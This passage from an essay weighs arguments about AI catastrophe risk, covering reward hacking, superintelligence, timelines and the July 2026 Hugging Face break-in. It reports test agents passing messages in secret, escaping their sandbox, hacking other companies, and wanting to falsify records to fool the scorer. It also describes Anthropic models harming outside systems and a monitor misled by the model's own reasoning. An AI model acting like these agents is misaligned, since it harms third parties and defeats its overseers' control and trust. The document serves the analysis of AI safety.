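Byrnes thinks LeCun's design might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone works out what to put in the intrinsic cost. Some of LeCun's suggestions would make control harder because of instrumental convergence. A robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure it can recharge without anyone's permission, and a curious one has a reason to escape from people who give it dull work. Designers could leave out hunger and pain, but a machine may need curiosity to learn at all.

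People also have drives such as hunger and curiosity, yet most of them work well with others. Byrnes replies that people have other motives too, including kindness and respect for social norms. Someone without those motives might cooperate only while it benefited them.

The social parts of the cost function therefore matter most, but LeCun's paper covers them in a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer would build them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A neural network learns to predict the ratings, and developers then build it permanently into the cost function. Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin. The robot could score perfectly on every question, because these people feel no pain and thank it constantly.

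A guardrail against restraining people would rule out that plan. But a search for high scores also finds the network's mistakes, which is a harder problem and one that Bengio's predictor shares. In another of Byrnes's examples, a robot gets high scores from watching films of happy people and learns to edit them, adding strange textures that push the score abnormally high. The critic can make similar mistakes because it has to evaluate plans unlike any it has encountered. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might deal with these problems.

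LeCun could fairly say that his paper was a sketch and that all of it needed more work. Byrnes anticipates this reply and argues that if someone published a plan to engineer a new intelligent species, with only a few vague sentences on whether it would care about people, researchers should stop and settle that question first. This is a good argument about priorities, but it doesn't show that the problem can't be solved. Byrnes points out that many people are kind, so some mechanism in the brain must make them that way.

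He made a similar criticism of *The Era of Experience* (2025), by Sutton and David Silver, who led development of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Silver and Sutton expect future AI to learn mainly from its own experience instead of from human writing. Its rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, and users' feedback would help decide which measurements count.

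In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn by reinforcement but "strenuously" disagrees that controlling it is straightforward. The difficulty is much the same as with LeCun's robot. A health assistant rewarded for good readings can earn reward by producing them even if the user is no healthier. If its reward also depends on the user's approval, it can earn reward by influencing what the user believes.

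Experience with language models may mislead developers about this problem. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that such failures will become serious again in the next generation of AI, because developers will have to write the reward function in code instead of ordinary language. That forecast depends on his view of how people will build AGI, and methods based on language models may be enough to build it.

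### When a higher score means a worse result

A proxy is something people measure because they can't measure what they really want. Exam results are a good proxy for learning until teachers start to teach only what will be in the exam. The tendency of a proxy to become less reliable once people aim for it is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Suppose an AI system makes a number of attempts to repair a faulty program. Its developers score each attempt by the percentage of tests the program passes, and the system submits the one with the highest score. An honest attempt is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 90, and its score matches its true quality. However, one attempt in 10,000 uses a trick that passes every test but leaves the program worthless.

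| Attempts | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.8 | 81.7 |
| 100 | 89.2 | 88.2 |
| 1,000 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| 10,000 | 96.3 | 33.1 |
| 100,000 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

A longer search gives a better program up to about a hundred attempts. After that, the score keeps rising while the program's quality collapses. The scoring rule does not change, and a developer who tested the system with a hundred attempts would have had little reason to distrust it.

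An engineer would reply that this trick is easy to catch, because no honest attempt scores above 90. Once the developers block it, 10,000 attempts produce an average quality of about 90. Developers fix many failures this way. But suppose another trick turns up once in a million attempts and scores 91. Developers might mistake that for a small improvement. Correction works as long as people can tell a successful trick from good work, which gets harder as the work gets harder to check.

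Reward hacking is when an AI system gets a high reward in ways its developers didn't intend. A commenter on Byrnes's essay about *The Era of Experience* tentatively thinks developers may have to solve much of this problem before they can build extremely capable AI. On this view, a system that games its tests is less useful, so companies would need a fix to make progress, and the same fix would reduce the danger.

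### The Hugging Face break-in

Proponents accept that correction works for ordinary machines, but they reply that it requires people to see a failure and survive it. The Comet crashes killed everyone aboard, but investigators could examine the wreckage and airlines could ground the other planes. Metal also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. If an AI system took control of the world, people would have no second attempt, and a system that behaved well only during tests would hide its fault until that point.

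The attack of July 2026 was a failure that people saw and survived. OpenAI was testing its models to learn how capable they were and what safeguards they would need. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to obtain a secret code. OpenAI ran the models with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers, and it intended the agents to work alone without internet access.

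OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents rarely gave up on 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into other companies' computers. Of the tasks they discussed in their messages during the incident, 93% were among these 198.

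OpenAI also invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the rest.

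Most of the agents had worked out the secret codes without Hugging Face. They broke into its computers to look for clues about how to fool the scoring program, which they expected to check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the break-in didn't raise their scores. This gives some support to the commenter's idea that reward hacking makes AI less useful, but it also shows that a system can be very capable at breaking into computers before anyone has solved reward hacking.

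The agents recorded doubts about what they were doing. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. A second decided against running unauthorized code, then ran it after another agent posted the word "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others from transferring private data. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents wanted to deceive the scoring program, and none mentioned deceiving people.

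### Bad sandboxes or bad goals?

LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. Much of the evidence fits his account. OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee who investigated the break-in concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported in July. OpenAI later found that running a model with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to compromise computer systems more than a hundredfold. The company also found that its existing monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but it hadn't applied that monitoring to the agents' tests.

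People also missed chances to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. On this evidence, LeCun is right that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with precautions it already had.

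His claim that the agents did what they were asked is weaker. OpenAI asked them to exploit particular pieces of software, but nobody asked them to attack another company or deceive the scoring program. Some stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might help the group. This is close to what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, although they did so to pass a test and showed no sign of wanting to control people.

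LeCun might answer that OpenAI had, in effect, asked for this behavior through training. OpenAI found that the model had begun to probe the limits of the test environment more often during one of its training runs, and that reward had then reinforced these attempts. But if "asked" means "rewarded", that answer also describes outer misalignment. OpenAI itself concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

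Both explanations can be true, because either a secure sandbox or agents that respected the limits of their task would have prevented the problem. The two sides disagree about which remedy will still work when agents are more capable. The result of the first repair gives proponents some support. In early July OpenAI's security team removed access that the agents had gained and rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the agents' messages. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again, and they were soon exchanging messages. The engineers had made a repair without understanding the cause, as happened with the first changes to the Comet. But the Comet's second failure led to the right repair, and the agents' second escape may do the same.

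OpenAI has since begun training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It also introduced monitoring and paused some of its training. The engineering argument predicts corrections like these, but OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot". In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), one of the outside investigators agrees and adds that it "might be the last one we get". A more capable group of agents might attract less attention. The July attack can't show how likely that is, because those agents made little effort to hide from people.

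Nobody has investigated the attack as thoroughly as air accident investigators would. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier training and the later attack on OpenAI's own computers. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and saw more than a thousand full transcripts, but they spent only six days at OpenAI and didn't check its account of the causes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

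A commenter on the investigators' report wanted OpenAI to allow the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. METR has also called for investigations that establish root causes and determine whether a developer's remedies would reliably address them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anyone who relies on the comparison with aviation has good reason to want such investigations too, since aircraft became safer partly because investigators didn't have to rely on the manufacturer's account of what went wrong.

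### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, the earliest in January 2026. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Each worked alone and stuck to its assigned exercise. Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, which is almost the same explanation as LeCun's.

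Anthropic at first described the incidents in July as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement after further experiments. In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic replayed parts of the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model more readily acknowledged that it might cause harm, but it carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

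In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's experiments suggest that additional alignment training may explain part of the improvement. This is evidence that developers can correct such behaviour, but 30% is still high. A model that faced ten such situations, each with an independent 30% risk, would do something harmful in at least one of them about 97% of the time. Anthropic thinks the situations are unlikely in ordinary use. It is also cautious about applying the results to the real world, because the later models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

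Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to the same false conclusion that nothing was real. The calculation with three safeguards assumed that they fail independently. When the same argument misleads both the model and its monitor, the monitor adds much less protection than the calculation assumed.

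Developers publish system cards, reports on the tests they run before releasing a model, and some cards have rated the risk from misalignment as low. Anthropic's cards had described milder forms of the behaviour seen in these incidents, but the company says its tests before release "did not warn us" that the problem was so severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, and has now added one. A low rating is useful evidence about the situations tested, but it comes from a company with a product to sell and can't cover situations nobody has thought of.

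Marcus rejects the forecast of near-term extinction but thinks the comparison with cars supports much stricter action. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), he argues that companies should withdraw these agents until they can fix them, as a manufacturer would recall a car with defective brakes. Someone can therefore accept the whole engineering argument and still think developers are moving too fast.

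### Can AI do the correcting?

The most encouraging evidence that developers can correct failures comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, so this evidence also comes from a developer. They asked AI agents to find training methods that would reduce each of ten well-known failures, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and reward hacking.

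Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. They shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate monitor checked their code for cheating.

To address the proxy problem, Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five different tests and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is low if any one of them is low. A method that removed 64% of the problem on one test and 1% on another would have an ordinary average of 32.5% but a geometric mean of 8%. They also kept one test hidden from the agents. When they let agents work towards a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

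With several tests, the best method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents outperformed experienced researchers' best ideas on all seven failures for which the researchers submitted any. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

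The mitigations were also only partial. In two runs on flattery, the agents closed between 23% and 30% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The trained models became somewhat worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, although each drop was small enough to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result.

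Most of the models in the study were tiny by current standards, with between 2 and 7 billion adjustable numbers. A smaller trial came closer to the problem that proponents care about, where people must rely on one AI to correct a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on this data, the early version scored 65% on a broad test of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already received some training in good behaviour before Sonnet 5 began.

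The study shows that developers can cheaply reduce a failure once they know about it and can measure it well. Much of what engineers do for cars and aircraft is of this kind. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to failures that are hard for people to judge, and they didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also warn that some failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. Anthropic was in that position before it discovered what its models had done.

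## Is superhuman AI possible, and is it too far off to worry about?

The standard case starts from the premise that people will build AGI and probably go well beyond it. Many sceptics reject this premise. If no machine could be much more capable than people, there would be little reason to fear a takeover. But some of their objections imply only that such machines will take longer to arrive. In that case the danger remains, but people have more time to prepare.

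### Pinker's gadgets

Steven Pinker thinks proponents misunderstand what intelligence is. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he compared their idea of it to a magic potion that animals have a little of, people have more of, and computers will have even more of. He described real intelligence as a collection of gadgets, each using knowledge about one part of the world to reach one kind of goal. People have gadgets for finding food and winning friends, and computers have gadgets for recognising faces and simulating the climate.

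Pinker developed the idea in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published it on his blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. For example, a basketball strategy that is clever if you want to win is stupid if you want to lose, and one that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers would build better and better gadgets but never an all-purpose superintelligence.

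Aaronson replied by imagining a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If it worked with similar copies of other great minds, people would soon have little to do but carry out the machines' ideas. Aaronson wanted an example of a possible machine that nearly everyone would call superintelligent, so that only questions of engineering would remain. He didn't expect anyone to build AI this way.

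Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein believed that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself, and Pinker argued that a machine that gave the same opinion in seconds would be no wiser. He later compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Some machines fly and others see X-rays, he argued, but they use different technologies, and no single physiology provides all the powers. Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who couldn't see why one device should play music, keep accounts and send messages around the world. The idea made sense, even though the sceptic would have been right that such a device was very hard to build.

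The standard argument can hold even if intelligence is a collection of gadgets. Carlsmith's version requires only systems that outperform people at the tasks that bring power. Pinker gives no reason why one machine, or a group of cooperating machines, couldn't have all the relevant gadgets. To refute the argument this way, he would have to show that machines can't acquire some ability they would need to take power.

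### Experiments take time

Pinker's better argument is that any intelligent system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment, a point he repeated in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (September 2026). A machine can't work out the side effects of a new drug by thinking harder. Someone has to run the trial, and a faster computer won't make the patients respond sooner.

The time experiments take limits how much faster thinking can speed up research. Suppose a project takes ten years, three of them spent thinking and seven waiting for experiments. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster would finish in just over seven years, only 1.4 times as fast. If nine of the ten years were spent thinking, the machine would finish in about a year, almost ten times as fast.

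Pinker also doubted that speed would help much in finding new theories, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If every extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of theories to check, a thousandfold increase in speed allows for only about ten more choices in the same time. Aaronson thought this missed the point of his example, because a copy of Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for ignoring hopeless theories and would apply it a thousand times faster.

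The slowness of experiments protects people more in some fields than in others. It matters a great deal in medicine, but a machine can test a computer program or check a formal proof in seconds. The agents that attacked Hugging Face learned much of what they needed by trying things on other people's computers. Pinker's argument therefore gives reason to doubt that a new superintelligence would invent unstoppable weapons overnight. It gives much less reason to doubt a slower takeover through hacking, money and persuasion, though people would have longer to notice one.

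### Do abilities improve together?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a number called g, for general intelligence, and Pinker has long defended using it to compare people. The writer Sarah Constantin asked why, in that case, a machine couldn't have much more general intelligence than any human.

Pinker answered that g is "completely irrelevant" to AI. He compared g to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a better engine usually has a better sound system too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could design a "supervehicle" by extending it upwards. He added that simple programs from the 1970s could beat people at parts of an IQ test, such as remembering strings of digits, without being any closer to driving a car. The writer Richard Hanania has suggested that arguments about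 g prime people to imagine a single scale that runs through every species and on to machines.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20%, thinks the matter is simpler. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), he argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will eventually surpass people. He points out that the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

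He also cites studies of animals. Reader, Hager and Laland compared 62 primate species on how often scientists had reported them inventing new behaviour, learning from one another, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving others. Species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the rest. In Alexander's other main example, MacLean and colleagues gave mammals and birds two tests of self-control and found that species with larger brains did better. This is weaker evidence for a general factor, because two tests of self-control show little about whether unrelated abilities go together.

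Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared 591 language models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor. This may be partly because a developer with more computing power and better data can improve all of a model's abilities at once. So Pinker is right that a general factor doesn't explain how a system works, but Alexander's forecast only requires that the abilities keep improving together.

Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect this just below the human level. That alone doesn't show that machines can go far above it. Aaronson, like Carlsmith, thinks human brains are unlikely to be near the limit of what is possible. Aaronson adds that brains had to run on little energy, and that evolution didn't select for skill at algebraic number theory. Stephen Casper, an AI governance researcher, is less sure that the limit is far above the human level.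 He defends that view in Shapira's recorded debate *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, while also supporting a pause in AI development.

### Will language models get there?

Other sceptics think that human-level machines are possible but that developers are building the wrong kind. LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He thinks that an intelligent machine needs a world model, like the one in his objective-driven design, and that text is a poor source for one.

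To support this, he calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, based on about 16,000 waking hours and optic nerves that carry roughly two million bytes a second. That is comparable to all the text used to train a large language model, and most of the visual data concerns how objects behave. However, people blind from birth also grow up to understand the world, so the amount of visual data can't be essential.

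LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers because they produce one small piece of text at a time. If each piece has a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, a 1,000-piece answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-piece answer has almost no chance. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if the model never corrects a mistake. A programming agent can run its code and fix it if it fails. This is one reason agents now complete tasks far longer than LeCun's calculation would allow.

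Hawkins has a different account of what is missing. In *A Thousand Brains*, he argued that an intelligent machine must keep learning throughout its life, learn by moving around, and store its knowledge in something like the neocortex's maps. He kept this view after ChatGPT appeared, predicting in an interview quoted in the forum thread *Seeking a Jeff Hawkins quote* that machines intelligent in the way people are "will work similarly to the brain". But a machine needn't think like a person to be dangerous, even if he is right about machines that do. Pinker himself pointed out in 2022 that an artificial system can match or exceed a natural one while working differently, as an aeroplane does.

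Marcus wants developers to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, software that works with explicit facts and rules. He argued for this on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, and in September 2026 he still disputed that the latest models amount to AGI. Developers have since moved partly towards this approach by letting language models write and run ordinary programs. He could therefore be right about language models on their own and still underestimate the systems that companies build around them.

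These criticisms would postpone the danger, but they would remove it only if nobody ever found a better method. Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, expected powerful AI by 2040 or much sooner if larger language models kept improving, and a much longer wait if they didn't. LeCun and Hawkins are both trying to find what current systems lack, and if either succeeded, the questions about motives and control would apply again.

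In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into useful products, and customers have to reorganise their work around them. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control by limiting what AI systems may do, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

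If automating the economy takes decades, people have more time to prevent gradual disempowerment. But slow adoption offers less protection against an AI system that escapes before anyone adopts it. For example, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015, Ng said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He argued that nobody had set foot on the planet yet, and researchers had real problems to solve in the meantime.

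Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that when to start on a problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long the solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work. If AGI is coming in 2050 and people need 20 years to learn how to control it, they have to begin by 2030. He also thought Ng had chosen the wrong comparison. Because companies are spending heavily to build more capable AI, Russell thought the situation was more like organising a move to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe there.

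Ng's position is strongest if early work would be wasted. An engineer designing safety rules for airliners in 1880 would probably have achieved little, and some early work on AI safety concerned machines quite unlike today's. But researchers can now study deception and resistance to shutdown in existing models, so they no longer have to guess what the machines will be like.

It is also hard to know that a technology is far away. Russell's example is Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

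Forecasts of AGI vary by decades. In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, expected it in 2047. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. They also use a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July, the forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would build its successor without human help.

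Even 2050 is within the lifetime of most people now alive. A sceptic would need to be confident that AGI is much further away than that to dismiss the standard case because of timing. People can also expect AGI soon and still reject the standard case. The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan has argued that something like AGI may already be here, yet in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he puts the risk of extinction in the same class as an alien landing.

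### How the predictions turned out

Alexander accuses Pinker of doubting at every stage that AI would get much further. The accusation is fair for some of Pinker's predictions but not for others.

In his 2019 essay, Pinker wrote that AI was "nowhere near" general intelligence. He said it could handle only problems with clear inputs and outputs, enormous sets of examples, and no need for step-by-step reasoning. That was a reasonable description of AI in 2019, and he didn't say how long it would last. But he also thought the field was in the inflationary phase of a hype cycle, and AI systems soon overcame most of the limits he had listed.

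By 2022 Marcus had shown that early GPT models could fail to work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. Pinker replied, "Perhaps, though I doubt it", but GPT-4 soon proved Alexander right. Pinker had added that success would not show that the models were approaching AGI, so being wrong about this does not refute his main thesis.

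He also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to write a legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate one. A year later, a New York court fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Pinker had underestimated how soon people would use these systems, but not how reliable they were. In July 2022, he thought AI wouldn't surpass human drivers for "years if not decades". Two years later, Waymo opened its driverless taxis to everyone in San Francisco, though only within a mapped area.

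Early in 2023, ChatGPT couldn't tell Pinker whether a woman who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m. had been alive at noon. Alexander quotes him as saying, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", but in Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), the sentence continues "but it will improve". Pinker also correctly predicted that blunders would become rarer without disappearing. He has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*.

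Other sceptics made the same kind of mistake. LeCun said in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models could correctly answer a question about what happens to the object. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter once doubted that AGI would arrive in the next couple of centuries, according to LessWrong's *AGI skepticism*. Aaronson reported that by 2022 Hofstadter was terrified of how powerful systems like GPT would become.

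People who warned about AI have also been wrong, usually by expecting too much too soon. In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the century. In 2016 Hinton, who was not yet warning about extinction, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, but hospitals still train them. Hassabis was more cautious, saying at the end of 2018 that his company's success at chess and Go did not mean AGI was close, according to VentureBeat's *AGI is nowhere close to being a reality*.

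This sample is small, and Alexander chose Pinker's statements in order to criticise him. Still, the sceptics' clearest errors since 2019 have been predictions that language models wouldn't manage a particular task. Predictions about AGI itself are harder to score, because people don't agree on what would count as AGI. The two sides may also disagree less than they appear to. When Marcus and Alexander offered bets in 2022 on what AI would do by 2030, Aaronson noticed that their probabilities were much closer than their language suggested.

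### What the tests measure

METR, the organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, measures how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this "time horizon" at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

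Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. ARC-AGI-3, a narrower test from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, early 2026) |
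| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

METR's tasks are too short to measure the latest models well, and METR calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. In March it also corrected its figures for recent models, lowering them by up to 20%. By other estimates, the time horizon has been doubling about every four months. If it was 16 hours in March 2026 and the trend continued, it would reach a working month of about 167 hours in spring 2027. But a model that succeeds half the time on neatly defined tasks is still far from a dependable employee.

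Epoch's index can't show whether intelligence is one quantity, because Epoch assumes a single scale when it calculates the scores. The ARC-AGI-3 results give each side some support. In March 2026, models that could do hours of skilled programming failed almost completely at games that people can solve, which is the unevenness Pinker describes. Within six months the best score, by GPT-6 Astra, had passed 60%, much as Alexander would predict. The same model scored 99.9% when it used software features that OpenAI had designed to manage its memory, so the result depends heavily on the software used with the model. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

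### Can AI speed up its own development?

In Good's intelligence explosion, each improvement to AI makes it better at finding the next one. But later improvements may be harder to find, so the process speeds up only if the gain in ability outweighs the added difficulty.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and whenever their ability doubles they work twice as fast. The first doubling takes 12 months.

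| Work needed for each doubling | Length of the first four doublings |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much as the last | 12, 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12 and 12 months |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27 and 40.5 months |

In the first case, progress keeps accelerating until it reaches some physical limit, and all the doublings together take less than four years. In the last case, progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster.

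Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find. By the 2010s, doubling the density of chips took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research can also be held up by its slowest part, such as building factories or running experiments. Energy and materials are limited. And in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, enormous increases in computing power have brought much smaller gains in performance.

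The chip example is less discouraging than it sounds, because the industry doubled the density of its chips about twenty times in that period, so each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the one before. If AI progress followed the same pattern and each doubling of ability made research twice as fast, progress would accelerate even more than in the first row of the table. Thorstad's point about computing power is more damaging, because it casts doubt on whether doubling ability would double the speed of research. Bottlenecks would also limit the acceleration. If half of a developer's time goes on training runs that it can't shorten, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace.

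Pinker raised a related objection in his 2019 essay: a self-improving machine would have to build its own processors and power supply, which it couldn't do unless people gave it control of much of the world's industry. But better software can improve AI on existing chips, and companies are already building more chips and data centres because they expect to profit from them.

Without an intelligence explosion, the standard argument loses its fastest scenario, in which one system goes from roughly human ability to overwhelming power in days. Ordinary research could still produce superhuman systems, and Cappelen and colleagues argue that large numbers of roughly human-level systems might be enough to pose an existential risk. Slower progress would mainly help people who hope to correct failures as they appear, by giving them more time between generations of AI.

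AI systems now do a good deal of AI research, but it is less clear whether they are speeding up progress. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by the company's own models. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

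Agents did worse in an outside test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents were much better at writing code and running experiments than at producing findings that experts would accept.

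If AI were already speeding up AI research greatly, new models should be improving faster than before. Epoch's index began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, but that was before AI did much of the research. Between August 2025 and September 2026, the best score rose by about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch had measured since 2024. Progress could still speed up, since developers began work on the models released in September well before Claude led a quarter of Anthropic's research.

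## Why do some people accept the danger and still want AGI soon?

A person can put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and still think that waiting would be worse. Meanwhile, people die of diseases that AGI might cure. If careful developers stop, careless ones may build AGI first. Humanity may also need AI's help against other dangers, including other people's AI. A few people also think that machines might rightly take our place.

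### The cost of waiting

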